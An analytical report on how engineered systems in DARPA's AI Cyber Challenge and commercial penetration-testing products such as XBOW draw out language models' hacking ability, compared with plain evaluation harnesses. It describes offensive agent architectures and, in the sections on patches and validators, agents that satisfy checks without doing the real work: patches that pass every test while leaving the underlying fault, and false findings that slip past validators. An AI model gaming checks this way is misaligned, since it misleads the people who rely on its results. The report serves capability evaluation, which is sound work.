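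The CRS then runs conventional checks on the patch. It rebuilds the program, confirms that the PoV no longer crashes it and, in every system except BugBuster, runs the project's own tests. If a check fails, the CRS sends the error message back to the model for another try. These checks can miss a bad patch. For example, a patch that deleted all captions would stop the crash, and would pass the tests if none of them covered captions. For this reason, three systems had a model judge at least some of their patches. Artiphishell also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for crashes that the patch had failed to prevent.

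Finally, the CRS decides what to submit. The organisers tested each patch against their own PoVs for the bug and every team's, and a second patch for the same bug lowered a team's accuracy. Four systems used an ordinary algorithm to choose the smallest set of patches that stopped all known crashes. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse would also submit patches for bugs they could not trigger, but only after a delay. FuzzingBrain, for example, waited until half the time had passed.

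### Seven ways to divide the work

The teams differed most in how far they trusted models. BugBuster used them mainly for seeds and patches and relied on three kinds of fuzzer to find bugs. In delta scans, one kind targeted the functions that had changed. The team ran a single patching agent design with 16 combinations of settings and background information. lkmidas writes that the team's mentor urged them to make familiar methods stable rather than chase new ones.

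Lacrosse also left finding crashes to fuzzers. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes it as an updated version of a CRS from almost ten years earlier, with 300 to 500 fuzzing agents under a central scheduler. Lacrosse used models to describe crashes and write patches, starting with a cheap model and moving to more expensive ones if that failed.

Trail of Bits gave models a larger role in Buttercup, but its engineers set the order of the steps in advance. In the patching part, which has fewer than 6,000 lines of Python, one agent finds the cause, a second chooses a strategy, a third writes the patch and a fourth studies failures. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-tier ones would be enough once engineers had broken the problem into small pieces. According to Kim and colleagues, the team used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

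Shellphish, a team led from Arizona State University, tried a very wide range of techniques. Its system, Artiphishell, has 53 components, and the team had to write its own software to start them and pass data between them. In the best-known component, Grammar Guy, a model writes a grammar (a formal description of valid input) and keeps improving it based on which code the fuzzers still can't reach. Another component uses a model to add notes to the program under test so that the fuzzers can detect when they are making progress.

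Atlantis is just as broad but has more redundancy. On each challenge it ran two bug-finding modules, one specialised in C or Java and one that handled both languages, so that a fault in one would not stop the other. It had eight patching agents, six the team's own and two based on existing open-source coding agents, and accepted the first patch that passed its checks. Team Atlanta was the only team to train its own model, a version of Meta's Llama that picked out the code a patching agent needed.

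RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain are built around models. Everything in RoboDuck is organised around its list of candidate bugs, from finding and filtering them to writing patches and matching them to reports. Its agents had a lot of autonomy but few general-purpose tools. According to lkmidas, the agent that wrote PoVs could not read the code directly and had to ask other agents, including one that could search the source code and one that could run a debugger.

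FuzzingBrain has a much simpler structure, with 23 strategies that are each a separate Python script. Ten try to produce PoVs and 13 write patches. About 100 virtual machines ran them in parallel, and if one company's model failed to respond, the system moved to the next on its list. Although FuzzingBrain was the most model-driven system, its developers, Sheng and colleagues, report that a conventional fuzzer ran alongside the models throughout and reused their failed inputs. Trail of Bits had inferred from an interview, before the code was public, that FuzzingBrain turned to fuzzing only when its models failed.

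These labels do not match very well with how many model calls each system made. Kim and colleagues report about 614,000 calls for Buttercup, which observers classed as a conventional system with AI added, and only 123,000 for FuzzingBrain. BugBuster made the fewest, at 37,500, and Atlantis the most, at almost 700,000.

### Compared with a plain command loop

The table compares the competition systems with a plain command loop, the set-up behind most published assessments.

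| | Plain command loop | Competition systems |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Usually one target and one goal, such as reading a secret file | Any number of bugs in each project, with up to eight challenges at once |
| Material | Sometimes the source code | Always the source code, build scripts and fuzz targets |
| Next step | The model decides | Fixed program logic decides between stages, and models decide within some of them |
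| Where to look | The model decides | Static analysers, code changes and model rankings produce a list |
| Fuzzing | Only if the model starts it and the time limits allow | Continuous, on up to thousands of cores |
| Attempts | Separate runs that share nothing | Many parallel workers that mostly share inputs and crashes |
| Memory | The history of commands, perhaps shortened | Databases and shared files outside the model |
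| Checking | Often only at the end, when the model returns the secret | Automatic, after every suspected crash and every patch |
| Models | One | Usually several, from two or three companies |
| Budget | 2.5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt at AISI | Up to 135,000 dollars per team; Atlantis used roughly 90 million tokens per challenge, plus computing |
| Preparation | A general agent that evaluators reuse across tasks | A year of work and about 2 million dollars per team |

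In several rows, the difference is smaller than it looks. A model with a command line can start a fuzzer, write a seed script or rebuild the program with a sanitizer if the evaluator has installed the tools. The CRS ensures these steps happen every time, whether or not the model initiates them. This should matter less as models get better at planning their own work. The simple set-up that Carlini and colleagues used with Mythos Preview in 2026 had only a few of the items in the right-hand column.

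Some of the engineering has no bearing on hacking ability. The teams added bundles, patch selection and most of their duplicate handling to earn points or avoid penalties. An attacker who wants one working bug in the photo program needs none of these, and doesn't need to run eight projects unattended for six days. The 2 million dollars per team is therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker would spend to get the same bug-finding ability out of a model. The thousands of processor cores are harder to dismiss, because a model in a small container cannot make up for them by planning well.

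The engineering could also hold back a newer model. Theori kept RoboDuck's agents from using the command line and from reading code line by line because the mid-2025 models it was working with were easily sidetracked. A model that can manage a long investigation by itself might do better without those restrictions. The best feasible system $h^*$ in the headroom formula therefore depends on the model, and putting a 2026 model into one of these seven systems unchanged could underestimate the model's headroom.

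## What the models contributed to the competition results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted and patched 43 of those. A bug counts towards these totals if any system found or patched it, so no single system did this well. The totals also combine the models' work with that of the fuzzers, which ran in all seven systems. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues later tested how many of the same bugs ordinary fuzzers could find without a model.

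### Conflicting totals

Some sources report that the systems found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities, and others report 86%. Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give 54 out of 70, or 77%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the share to 86%. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* includes the same correction, but an article by the ACTION AI Institute, whose research went into Artiphishell, still gives 77%. The seven vulnerabilities dropped from the total probably belonged to challenges that didn't count. Carney lists 53 challenges, while Zhang and colleagues exclude five that had no fuzz targets, leaving 48.

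DARPA writes that the teams patched "68% of the vulnerabilities identified" in the final, but the 43 bugs they patched were 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of the 63 that the organisers planted. DARPA compares this 68% with 25% in the semifinal, which was also a share of all the planted bugs (15 of 59). As a share of the bugs they found, the teams patched 68% in the semifinal (15 of 22) and 80% in the final, so much of the apparent improvement in patching comes from finding more bugs.

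Counts of the real, unplanted vulnerabilities range from 18 to 27. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, before the organisers had finished reporting them to the maintainers. Zhang and colleagues later used the competition's records to count 25 in ten projects. In *Hack to the Future*, an article for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Woeste gives 27 candidates and writes that engineers reproduced all of them. These counts come from different stages of checking, and related crashes may be counted as one bug in one list and several in another.

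A crash that engineers can reproduce is not always a security problem. According to Woeste, some of the 27 bugs were not what the projects treat as vulnerabilities. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, for example, warn users to expect any type of error when it processes a document. At least some of the real bugs could also be found without a model. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found one, and Woeste thinks that ordinary fuzzing rediscovered some before the reports reached the maintainers, because the teams had already given the projects their fuzz targets.

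### What fuzzing could find on its own

For their baseline, Zhang and colleagues ran standard fuzzers in parallel and let them share useful inputs. They used 16 processor cores for up to six hours per target, in three runs. The fuzzers could find 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. Combining this with the competition results gives four groups:

| | Fuzzing could find | Fuzzing missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
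| At least one system found | 32 | 22 | 54 |
| No system found | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 29 | 63 |

Ordinary fuzzing could therefore have found 59% of what the seven systems found. The floor from the discussion of headroom, $P(\text{no model}, h^*, b^*)$, is roughly 34/63, or 0.54, while the systems together reached 0.86.

Fuzzing could find 30 of the 40 bugs in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Of the 22 bugs that only the systems found, 8 were in C and 14 in Java. Fuzzing probably does worse in Java because the two languages have different kinds of bug. A C program that copies too many bytes often crashes on almost any oversized input, as in the caption example. Many of the planted Java bugs instead let an attacker run a command or reach files outside the permitted folder. These bugs occur only if the input contains something meaningful, such as a file path, which random changes rarely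 produce.

The figure of 34 also depends on choices that the organisers and researchers made. The organisers made most of the nine bugs in two projects, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, easy for fuzzers to find because they wanted those challenges to test patching and the removal of duplicates. This raises the baseline figure. But the baseline used only 96 core-hours per target (16 cores for six hours), whereas the plan for Atlantis, the largest system, allowed about 18,000 core-hours per challenge, divided among all of a project's fuzz targets. With that much computing power, plain fuzzing might have found more than 34.

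The rule that only crashes counted also suited fuzzers. The floor would probably be far lower for logic bugs.

### The 22 bugs that fuzzing missed

Of the 22 bugs the systems found beyond the reach of fuzzing, 15 were among the 30 in delta scans, where the system knew which lines had recently changed. Only 7 were among the 33 in full scans. In delta scans with a planted bug, the change covered between 163 and 1,407 lines, few enough for a model to read in full. An attacker can also read new changes to an open-source project, so the advantage is realistic. But the delta-scan results are weaker evidence that the models of 2025 could find an old bug in a large, unfamiliar program.

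After reading the change, the system still had to produce a file that made the program crash. In several cases, the file needed a complicated structure that random changes to the file would almost always break. One bug in curl required a series of records, each with a type, a length and a value. Another bug required a PDF with a particular kind of form embedded in it.

Other bugs could be reached only by an input that met a certain condition, like the checksum in the photo program. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of text that must match a pattern, file paths hidden behind symbolic links, compressed data and arithmetic checks. A fuzzer gets little useful feedback in these cases because an almost correct input usually fails in the same way as a completely wrong one. A model can work backwards from the condition to an input that meets it.

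At least two of the 22 were artificial, like the "crashycrashy" bugs in the practice rounds. They were backdoors in curl and the Java library Commons Compress, and the organisers had labelled them with the word "flag".

There is some evidence that the models deserve credit for the 22. Zhang and colleagues point out that only a few teams improved their fuzzers by conventional means, yet most systems found bugs that plain fuzzing missed. The clearest example is FuzzingBrain, which found several of these bugs although its only bug-finding techniques were ordinary parallel fuzzers and models.

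However, nobody reran the same systems with the models switched off, so some of the 22 could be due to extra computing, to sample files teams had collected beforehand, or to the better Java sanitizers in Atlantis and Artiphishell. Each system also ran only once in the scored round, so luck may have affected which bugs it found. The study was peer reviewed at USENIX Security, but Zhang and colleagues include competition organisers and members of several competing teams. The figure of 22 is the best available estimate of what the models added, and it could be off by several bugs either way.

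The teams' accounts of which component produced each proof of vulnerability do not establish how much the models contributed. Kim and colleagues credit 71.2% of Atlantis's proofs to a single engine and only 5.9% to its model agent, whereas Trail of Bits estimates that models produced about 90% of FuzzingBrain's proofs through direct reasoning. These figures show which component reached the crash first. Because Atlantis's components shared inputs, a fuzzer could get the credit after a model had supplied a nearly correct file. In FuzzingBrain, a model could get the credit for a bug that the fuzzers would have found an hour later.

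A comparison of the systems' results by language is more informative:

| System | Correct proofs | Points for finding bugs in C | Points for finding bugs in Java | Correct patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 43 | 52.6 | 27.0 | 31 of 37 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | 28 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 19 of 24 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 34 | 22.7 | 31.6 | 20 of 63 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 14 of 60 | 153.7 |
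| Artiphishell | 28 | 31.4 | 16.5 | 11 of 11 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 41 | 49.1 | 21.1 | 3 of 4 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1 of 3 | 9.6 |

The two systems built around models, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, scored highest on Java and poorly on C. Theori (2025) describes RoboDuck as able to produce proofs without any fuzzing. BugBuster, which relied on fuzzers, did nearly as well as the winner on C. These results are what we would expect if fuzzers were enough for most of the C bugs and models were necessary for most of the Java ones. The comparison is imperfect because the systems also differed in reliability. Atlantis, for example, failed on every challenge from Apache POI, which had seven of the 23 Java bugs.

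Plain fuzzing could find 34 bugs, and five of the seven systems produced no more correct proofs than that. Their totals may even include a few real bugs, which also earned points. But researchers ran the fuzzing test afterwards in a laboratory, where they didn't have to run eight projects at once or recover from a crash without human help.

### What stopped the systems

Most of the problems were mundane. Wireshark's 47 compiled fuzz targets take up about 21 gigabytes, and one Wireshark challenge required roughly a terabyte of disk space in all. Zhang and colleagues think this disk requirement is probably why Buttercup and RoboDuck, which had been competitive early on, almost stopped scoring partway through the round. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. By then the system had produced more than 1,200 proofs, all for the same planted bug.

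Several teams lost points through mistakes in their own code or settings. BugBuster found the second-most bugs but finished sixth, largely because a fault in its patch submission code lost it most of the points for its patches. Shellphish set Artiphishell's model budget incorrectly. The winner, Team Atlanta, also came close to a serious failure. Hours after submitting the final version of Atlantis, it discovered a critical bug caused by one line of code.

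Other failures involved the checks on suspected bugs. An integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d shows up only with a particular sanitizer, and only Buttercup handled it correctly. One of the systemd bugs crashes the program only when the same input runs a second time. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it once, saw no crash and threw away a valid proof.

These failures explain how systems could miss bugs that fuzzers alone can find, but they are weak evidence about the limits of the models. The seven bugs that neither the systems nor plain fuzzing found are better evidence. Two were in curl, and an input could trigger them only after transformations such as AES encryption. The models kept making up the results of these calculations instead of running a program to compute them. The other five were in Java. The hardest group of Java bugs was six that made the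 program hang or run out of memory, all behind a single fuzz target in the PDFBox library. Once a system had triggered one of the shallow bugs, repeated timeouts kept it from getting to the deeper ones.

### Patches that pass every test

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple patching agents on the planted vulnerabilities: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis, run on its own. Claude Code fixed 33 of the 63 bugs and MultiRetrieval fixed 31. Between them they fixed 36, including nine that no system patched in the competition. The seven competition systems together fixed 16 that neither agent did.

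Atlantis, the winning system, submitted 31 correct patches, a total that a single agent could match. But the agents had easier conditions, because they didn't have to find the bugs first or share time with dozens of other jobs. For example, Atlantis had 30 minutes to patch each bug, and building Wireshark took up most of that time, so it failed to fix a Wireshark bug that MultiRetrieval, one of its own components, could fix in the laboratory.

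The simple agents' patches were also wrong more often. Among patches that passed all the automatic tests, experts found 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be wrong. In the competition, 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong. The comparison somewhat favours Atlantis and Buttercup, which could patch only the bugs they had found and could hold back patches that looked doubtful.

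More engineering did not guarantee better patches. RoboDuck got 68% of its patches wrong and FuzzingBrain 77%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. All 11 of Artiphishell's patches were correct. Its strict filtering probably helped, but 11 patches are too few to show that it could reliably avoid wrong ones.

Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash without repairing the underlying fault. For bugs that made a program loop forever, agents often just added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. One patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. The extra checks in Atlantis and Buttercup appear to have removed some of the models' errors, but about one patch in five or six was still wrong.

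### Third place with basic techniques

Stability accounts for most of the differences in score. Atlantis was the only leading system that kept scoring in every phase of the round. Accuracy also mattered. RoboDuck would have finished ahead of Buttercup if it had not lost 16.3 points to penalties for wrong submissions. Trail of Bits (2025) credits accuracy for Buttercup's second place.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. A rough calculation supports this. At Atlantis's average of about 1.85 points per proof, the 34 bugs that fuzzing could find would earn 63 points. Atlantis earned an average of about 5.5 points per correct patch, and bundling a patch with its proof would add about 3.7. At those rates, the simple system would need 17 correct patches to pass RoboDuck's 210.7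 points.

This result partly weakens the headroom argument. If basic techniques were enough for third place, a high rank does not show that a team's engineering brought out hidden ability in its models, because the system may have ranked high simply by continuing to run. The 32 bugs that plain fuzzing could reach are not evidence of ability that an evaluation missed either, because finding them required no model.

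But the basic system would still depend on a language model to write its patches, and it would find none of the 22 bugs that fuzzing missed. Because of the breakdowns, the competition also probably understated what models and fuzzers could do together. The seven systems and the fuzzing baseline found 56 of the 63 bugs between them, far more than Atlantis did alone. A more reliable system with the same components might have come closer to that number.

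The 22 bugs count as headroom only if the same models would miss them in an ordinary evaluation harness, which the competition didn't test. A later experiment comes closer to testing this. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen et al., 2026) tested a rebuilt version of FuzzingBrain, with newer models, on the 40 planted C bugs. The new system found 36, the original FuzzingBrain found 14, and Atlantis found 29. Claude Code found 26 without any special bug-finding system around it. The 10-bug gap between Claude Code and the new system may be headroom, but the team had competed in the final and may have known the bugs when it designed the new system. The new system also runs fuzzers, and plain fuzzing could find 30 of the 40 bugs without any model, so the fuzzers may account for much of the gap.

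## Autonomous penetration-testing products

A penetration test is an attack that an organisation orders on its own computers to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Companies have long paid people to attack their websites this way, and several vendors now sell engineered systems that automate much of this work. Unlike the systems in DARPA's competition, these products attack a running website, often without its source code. Testers call an attack without source code a black-box test and one with source code a white-box test. A crash proves little here, so the product has to show that a weakness gives an attacker something useful, such as another customer's data.

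In August 2025 XBOW, a vendor of autonomous penetration-testing products, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 was far better at hacking inside XBOW's platform than OpenAI's own assessment suggested.

### From a web address to thousands of agents

Suppose a photo-sharing site lets users keep private albums, and each album's page has the album's number in its address. Because of a bug, any logged-in user can open someone else's album by changing the number.

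The product starts by mapping the site. According to XBOW, the map covers endpoints (the addresses that accept requests), the inputs each one takes and the steps for logging in. The customer can add documents, passwords or source code. On one job, the product found 530 endpoints where the customer's team expected 15 to 30.

The product must log in before it can reach the album bug. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published the design of a similar product, AWS Security Agent, which has a separate component for logging in. The component combines a model with conventional code to find the login page, try the passwords the customer supplied and keep the session open. Automatic scanners then list suspicious endpoints and, in white-box tests, write notes on the source code.

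Worker agents attack the site in two rounds. In the first, they go through a fixed list of tasks for each common type of weakness. In the second, a model uses the results so far to plan new tasks for this site. If the photo site's album numbers run in sequence, for example, the model might send a worker to check who can open the albums. Each worker has a time limit and tools such as a web fuzzer, which sends the site many generated requests.

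XBOW also gives its agents narrow goals and runs them briefly. According to a summary of XBOW's design by CodeAnt AI, another security vendor, each agent gets one part of the site, one class of bug and a fixed number of steps. A new agent starts without a long history of failed ideas, but short-lived agents can easily repeat each other's work. XBOW (2026) gives the example of agent 3,000 covering ground that agent 400 has already covered. A coordinator therefore keeps track of the whole site and decides what to test next. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, an academic system with a similar division into a coordinator, workers in isolated containers and a validator.

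Parts of these products exist only to protect the customer. For example, XBOW tests how well models judge whether a script is safe to run against a live site. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 was right 90.1% of the time and the far more powerful Mythos Preview 77.8%, although XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku. An attacker who doesn't mind damaging the site can leave out this safety check.

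Different jobs can go to different models, but XBOW also mixes models within a single job, a technique it calls an alloy. The program calls one model for some steps and another for the rest but keeps a single conversation, so each model treats the other's messages as its own (XBOW, 2025). If an attack needs five good ideas, and one model easily produces three of them and the other model the remaining two, the alloy may succeed where either model would fail alone.

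### Confirming a finding

These products check each finding with a validator. Sanitizers can't detect a bug like the one in the album site, so the developers write a separate check for each class of bug.

*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) gives the example of SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website can slip commands to its database. XBOW's agent has to supply two requests, one that makes the database wait one second and one that makes it wait five. A conventional program then replays both and measures the difference itself. The agent can adapt its requests to the oddities of each site without changing the check.

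A validator can be too loose or too strict. For a bug that exposes files on the server, accepting one request that returns a well-known system file lets through more false alarms, while requiring a script that fetches any file by name rejects more real bugs. Agents may also satisfy a check without finding a bug, and Dolan-Gavitt warns in slides that "cheating is easier than finding 0day".

The album bug is harder to validate because only the site's own rules determine who may see what. AWS has security experts describe in ordinary language what would count as proof for its product, and validating agents attempt the attack again. For the photo site, the proof might be that a second test account can open a picture that only the first should see.

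In AWS's own tests, its agent did better with feedback. It succeeded on 92.5% of CVE Bench, a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, when it could use the benchmark's grader to check after every step whether the attack had worked. Without the grader and the instructions that went with it, the agent succeeded on 80%.

Memorised training data also helped the agent in the second test, where it recognised some vulnerabilities by their catalogue numbers. AWS therefore tried a model whose training data ended before the benchmark came out, and the score fell to 65%. Some of that drop may be because the model was older and weaker. AWS gives no score for the same models in a plain command loop, so these figures don't show how much the engineering around the models improved their performance.

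### Two measurements of GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two kinds of hacking test. The first uses more than 100 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at high-school, college and professional level, covering websites, compiled programs, cryptography and other topics. The model had a Linux command line with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. GPT-5's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, did about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3, which kept the best score on the professional challenges.

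The second is a group of five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to plan an attack and carry it out in several steps. OpenAI ran each range 30 times. Given only a goal and an access key, neither gpt-5-thinking nor o3 solved any of them. With a rough plan as a hint, gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the easier ones. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk.

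XBOW published its own results eight days later. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) compares GPT-5 with the company's previous best engine, which combined Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

| | OpenAI | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 100 public CTF challenges; five simulated networks | An internal benchmark; live websites |
| System around the model | Command line with standard hacking tools | Purpose-built tools, specialised agents, a coordinator and validators |
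| Attempts | 16 per challenge and 30 per network, scored as pass@12 | Single runs for the head-to-head comparison |
| Limit on one attempt | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compared with | OpenAI's earlier models, including o3 | An alloy of Sonnet and Gemini |
| Result | About level with o3 on the challenges; no network solved without hints | 79% against 55% on the benchmark; nearly twice as many live sites hacked |

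The live websites belonged to companies on HackerOne, a service that pays outsiders for reporting bugs and on which XBOW's agent had already ranked highly. XBOW repeated a run from the previous week's Black Hat security conference, using the same agent but changing the model to GPT-5. The GPT-5 agent also needed fewer steps to build an exploit, with a median of 17 instead of 24. Its false-alarm rate on bugs that expose files fell from 18% to zero. On another class of web bug, however, some of its false findings got past XBOW's validator.

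"Doubling" describes some of these results better than others. On the benchmark, GPT-5 succeeded about 1.4 times as often as the alloy, or failed less than half as often. On live sites, the increase was just under twofold. The most dramatic result is that GPT-5 found 70% of the old set-up's vulnerabilities in a single run, while the old set-up found only 23% of GPT-5's. If both lists came from single runs, GPT-5's list would be three times as long (0.70/0.23). But XBOW does not state how many runs went into each list, and a list built from many runs is harder to match in a single run.

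### What XBOW's comparison supports

De Moor and Ziegler present their results as a demonstration that a platform can unlock ability that isolated tests miss. What they measured on the benchmark is

$$P(\text{GPT-5}, \text{XBOW}) - P(\text{alloy}, \text{XBOW}) = 0.79 - 0.55 = 0.24$$

Both terms use the same platform, so the 24 points are a difference between models. GPT-5's headroom would be

$$P(\text{GPT-5}, \text{XBOW}) - P(\text{GPT-5}, \text{simple harness})$$

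on the same tasks, and XBOW published no figure for the second term. If GPT-5 scored 75% on XBOW's benchmark in a simple harness, its headroom there would be 4 points. If it scored 40%, the headroom would be 39 points. XBOW's data fit either case.

If GPT-5 and the alloy scored the same in a simple harness on XBOW's tasks, the results would show that the platform adds 24 points more for GPT-5 than for the alloy. OpenAI did find a tie, but it was between GPT-5 and a different model, on different tasks.

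The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI's tests missed a difference between models that mattered for attacking websites. This probably holds even though GPT-5's 24-point lead on the platform was over the alloy, not o3. The alloy was De Moor and Ziegler's best engine, and they write that they "didn’t get much joy out of o3", so GPT-5's lead over o3 was probably larger.

### Why OpenAI's tests may have missed the difference

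The cyber ranges were too hard to reveal differences between the models. If a model fails all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, with 95% confidence. One model could therefore be many times better than another even if both scored zero.

The CTF score had the opposite problem, because pass@12 hides differences in reliability. A model that solves a challenge 20% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, compared with 99.8% for a model that solves it 40% of the time. The second model is twice as likely to succeed in a single run but scores only 7 points higher. This matters because XBOW found that GPT-5's advantage came partly from finding the same bugs more consistently.

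The tasks also differed. XBOW tests only web applications, which were one of five categories in OpenAI's set, so an improvement specific to websites would have had less effect on OpenAI's total. De Moor and Ziegler describe web testing as a search in which "you can plan very little", and early reasoning models did badly at it. DeepSeek R1, for example, reasoned for many minutes before sending the site a single request, then wrote an elaborate exploit in which every address was wrong. GPT-5 was better at gathering information first.

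GPT-5 may also have suited XBOW's platform for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. It wrote unusually long sequences of commands that, in a single step, explored the site and started the next stage of the attack depending on the result. Doing more in each step helps an agent that has a limited number of steps. In 2026, Ziegler acknowledged that models differ in this way and added a comparison by output tokens. The 2025 comparison of 17 steps with 24 does not correct for this difference.

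OpenAI's simple harness may not have brought out the model's full ability, as XBOW argues, but evidence suggests that better results didn't require a large platform. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of OpenAI's ranges twice without hints, which the full model never did. OpenAI says this is probably because the full model typically made shorter attempts. If so, instructing the full model to keep going might have revealed some of the ability that the test missed.

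Outside testers with modest set-ups also found evidence of the improvement in GPT-5 that OpenAI's in-house tests had missed. The same system card includes an assessment by Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which gave the model 50 turns per challenge. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It solved several that o3 could not, and did better on those both could solve. In one challenge, it worked out from log files how a computer on a network proved its identity, then impersonated the server to steal the flag.

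Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in live hacking competitions with new challenges that it could not have memorised. They pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. In some cases a person passed error messages back to the model. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams in one of the year's hardest events. They didn't enter o3, so the result doesn't measure the change from o3 to GPT-5.

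### XBOW's benchmark in 2026

XBOW's current internal benchmark consists of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities, each frozen at the vulnerable version. An agent gets 80 actions, each of which may be a whole script, and passes only if a validator confirms that it exploited the bug.

Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of these vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, gives the same results as relative reductions, with GPT-5.5's miss rate 75% lower than GPT-5's and 44% lower than Opus 4.6's. Ziegler also reports that GPT-5.5 without the source code beat GPT-5 with it. With the source code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler considers that version of the benchmark no longer useful.

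The 2026 results can be safely compared only with each other, not with the 2025 series. GPT-5 passed 79% of XBOW's benchmark in August 2025, a miss rate of 21%, but XBOW now gives GPT-5's miss rate as 40%, so the tasks or the limits must have changed in between.

In XBOW's tests on the same benchmark, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 without source code and 55% fewer with it. Opus 4.6 had a miss rate of 18%, so the first reduction implies a rate of about 10% for Mythos Preview, the same as GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview needed fewer output tokens to find a bug than any other model, but XBOW estimates that cheaper models with more time could match its accuracy for less money. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports that XBOW has since reached a similar conclusion about several mid-priced models, which would have lost track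 of long tasks six months earlier.

XBOW also tested models without either the source code or the live site. Removing the live site hurt performance more than removing the code, even though every vulnerability in the benchmark is visible in the code and a model could in principle find them all by reading it. Losing the live site hurt other models even more than Mythos Preview. An evaluation that gives a model only code may therefore understate what the model could do to a real website, however good the rest of the harness is. To correct this, evaluators would need to provide a running copy of the application, but not necessarily a platform like XBOW's.

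An agent that solves 90% of the benchmark won't necessarily find 90% of the weaknesses in any given website. Someone had already discovered each of these bugs, and a model may have read about some of them in training. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses 100 private black-box tasks, each requiring four steps that end in a completed attack. The best model in its November results, Claude Opus 5, solved only 22, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. BB Arena sells such tasks as training material, so it benefits if models appear to need more training, much as XBOW benefits if they appear to need a platform.

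### The same jump in a plain agent

A plain agent has shown much the same improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In 2024 XBOW commissioned 104 original web challenges and gave five professional testers 40 hours to solve as many as they could. XBOW (2026) writes that its system matched the most senior tester's result in 28 minutes. XBOW later made the challenges public, and Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran them with Codex and no security-specific additions:

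| Model | Average solved by plain Codex, public benchmark | Missed | Missed on XBOW's platform, internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 32.7% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 20.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 7.7% | 10% |

In both cases the miss rate fell to about a quarter. The two columns of misses come from different tasks, so the gap between them isn't evidence that either Codex or XBOW's platform is better. But the difference between the models was visible even with the plain agent.

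Part of the improvement in Codex came from a larger budget. Dhakal and colleagues capped spending at $0.75 per challenge for GPT-5 and $5 for GPT-5.5. Counting only solutions that cost $0.75 or less, GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of the 104 challenges. Its training data may also have included discussions of the public challenges, although Dhakal and colleagues replaced every flag with a random one. With similar models, published scores for two specialised systems, one of them MAPTA, were only 5 to 10 points above plain Codex.

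XBOW now makes a more modest case for its platform. Ciccone (2026) writes in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* that a frontier model pointed at a web application will probably find something, which might be enough for an attacker, but a defender needs to find as many of the weaknesses as possible. For example, if a site has three bugs and an agent independently misses each one 40% of the time, it misses all three only 6% of the time. Even GPT-5 would then get an attacker in on most attempts, but it would usually leave a defender with an incomplete list. A platform that improves coverage can therefore be worth buying even if it adds little to what an attacker could already do.

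### Whether official assessments saw the later jumps

Government and contracted testers did see large improvements in the models that followed. Using its simple agent, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the existing trend in time horizons. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a smaller change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

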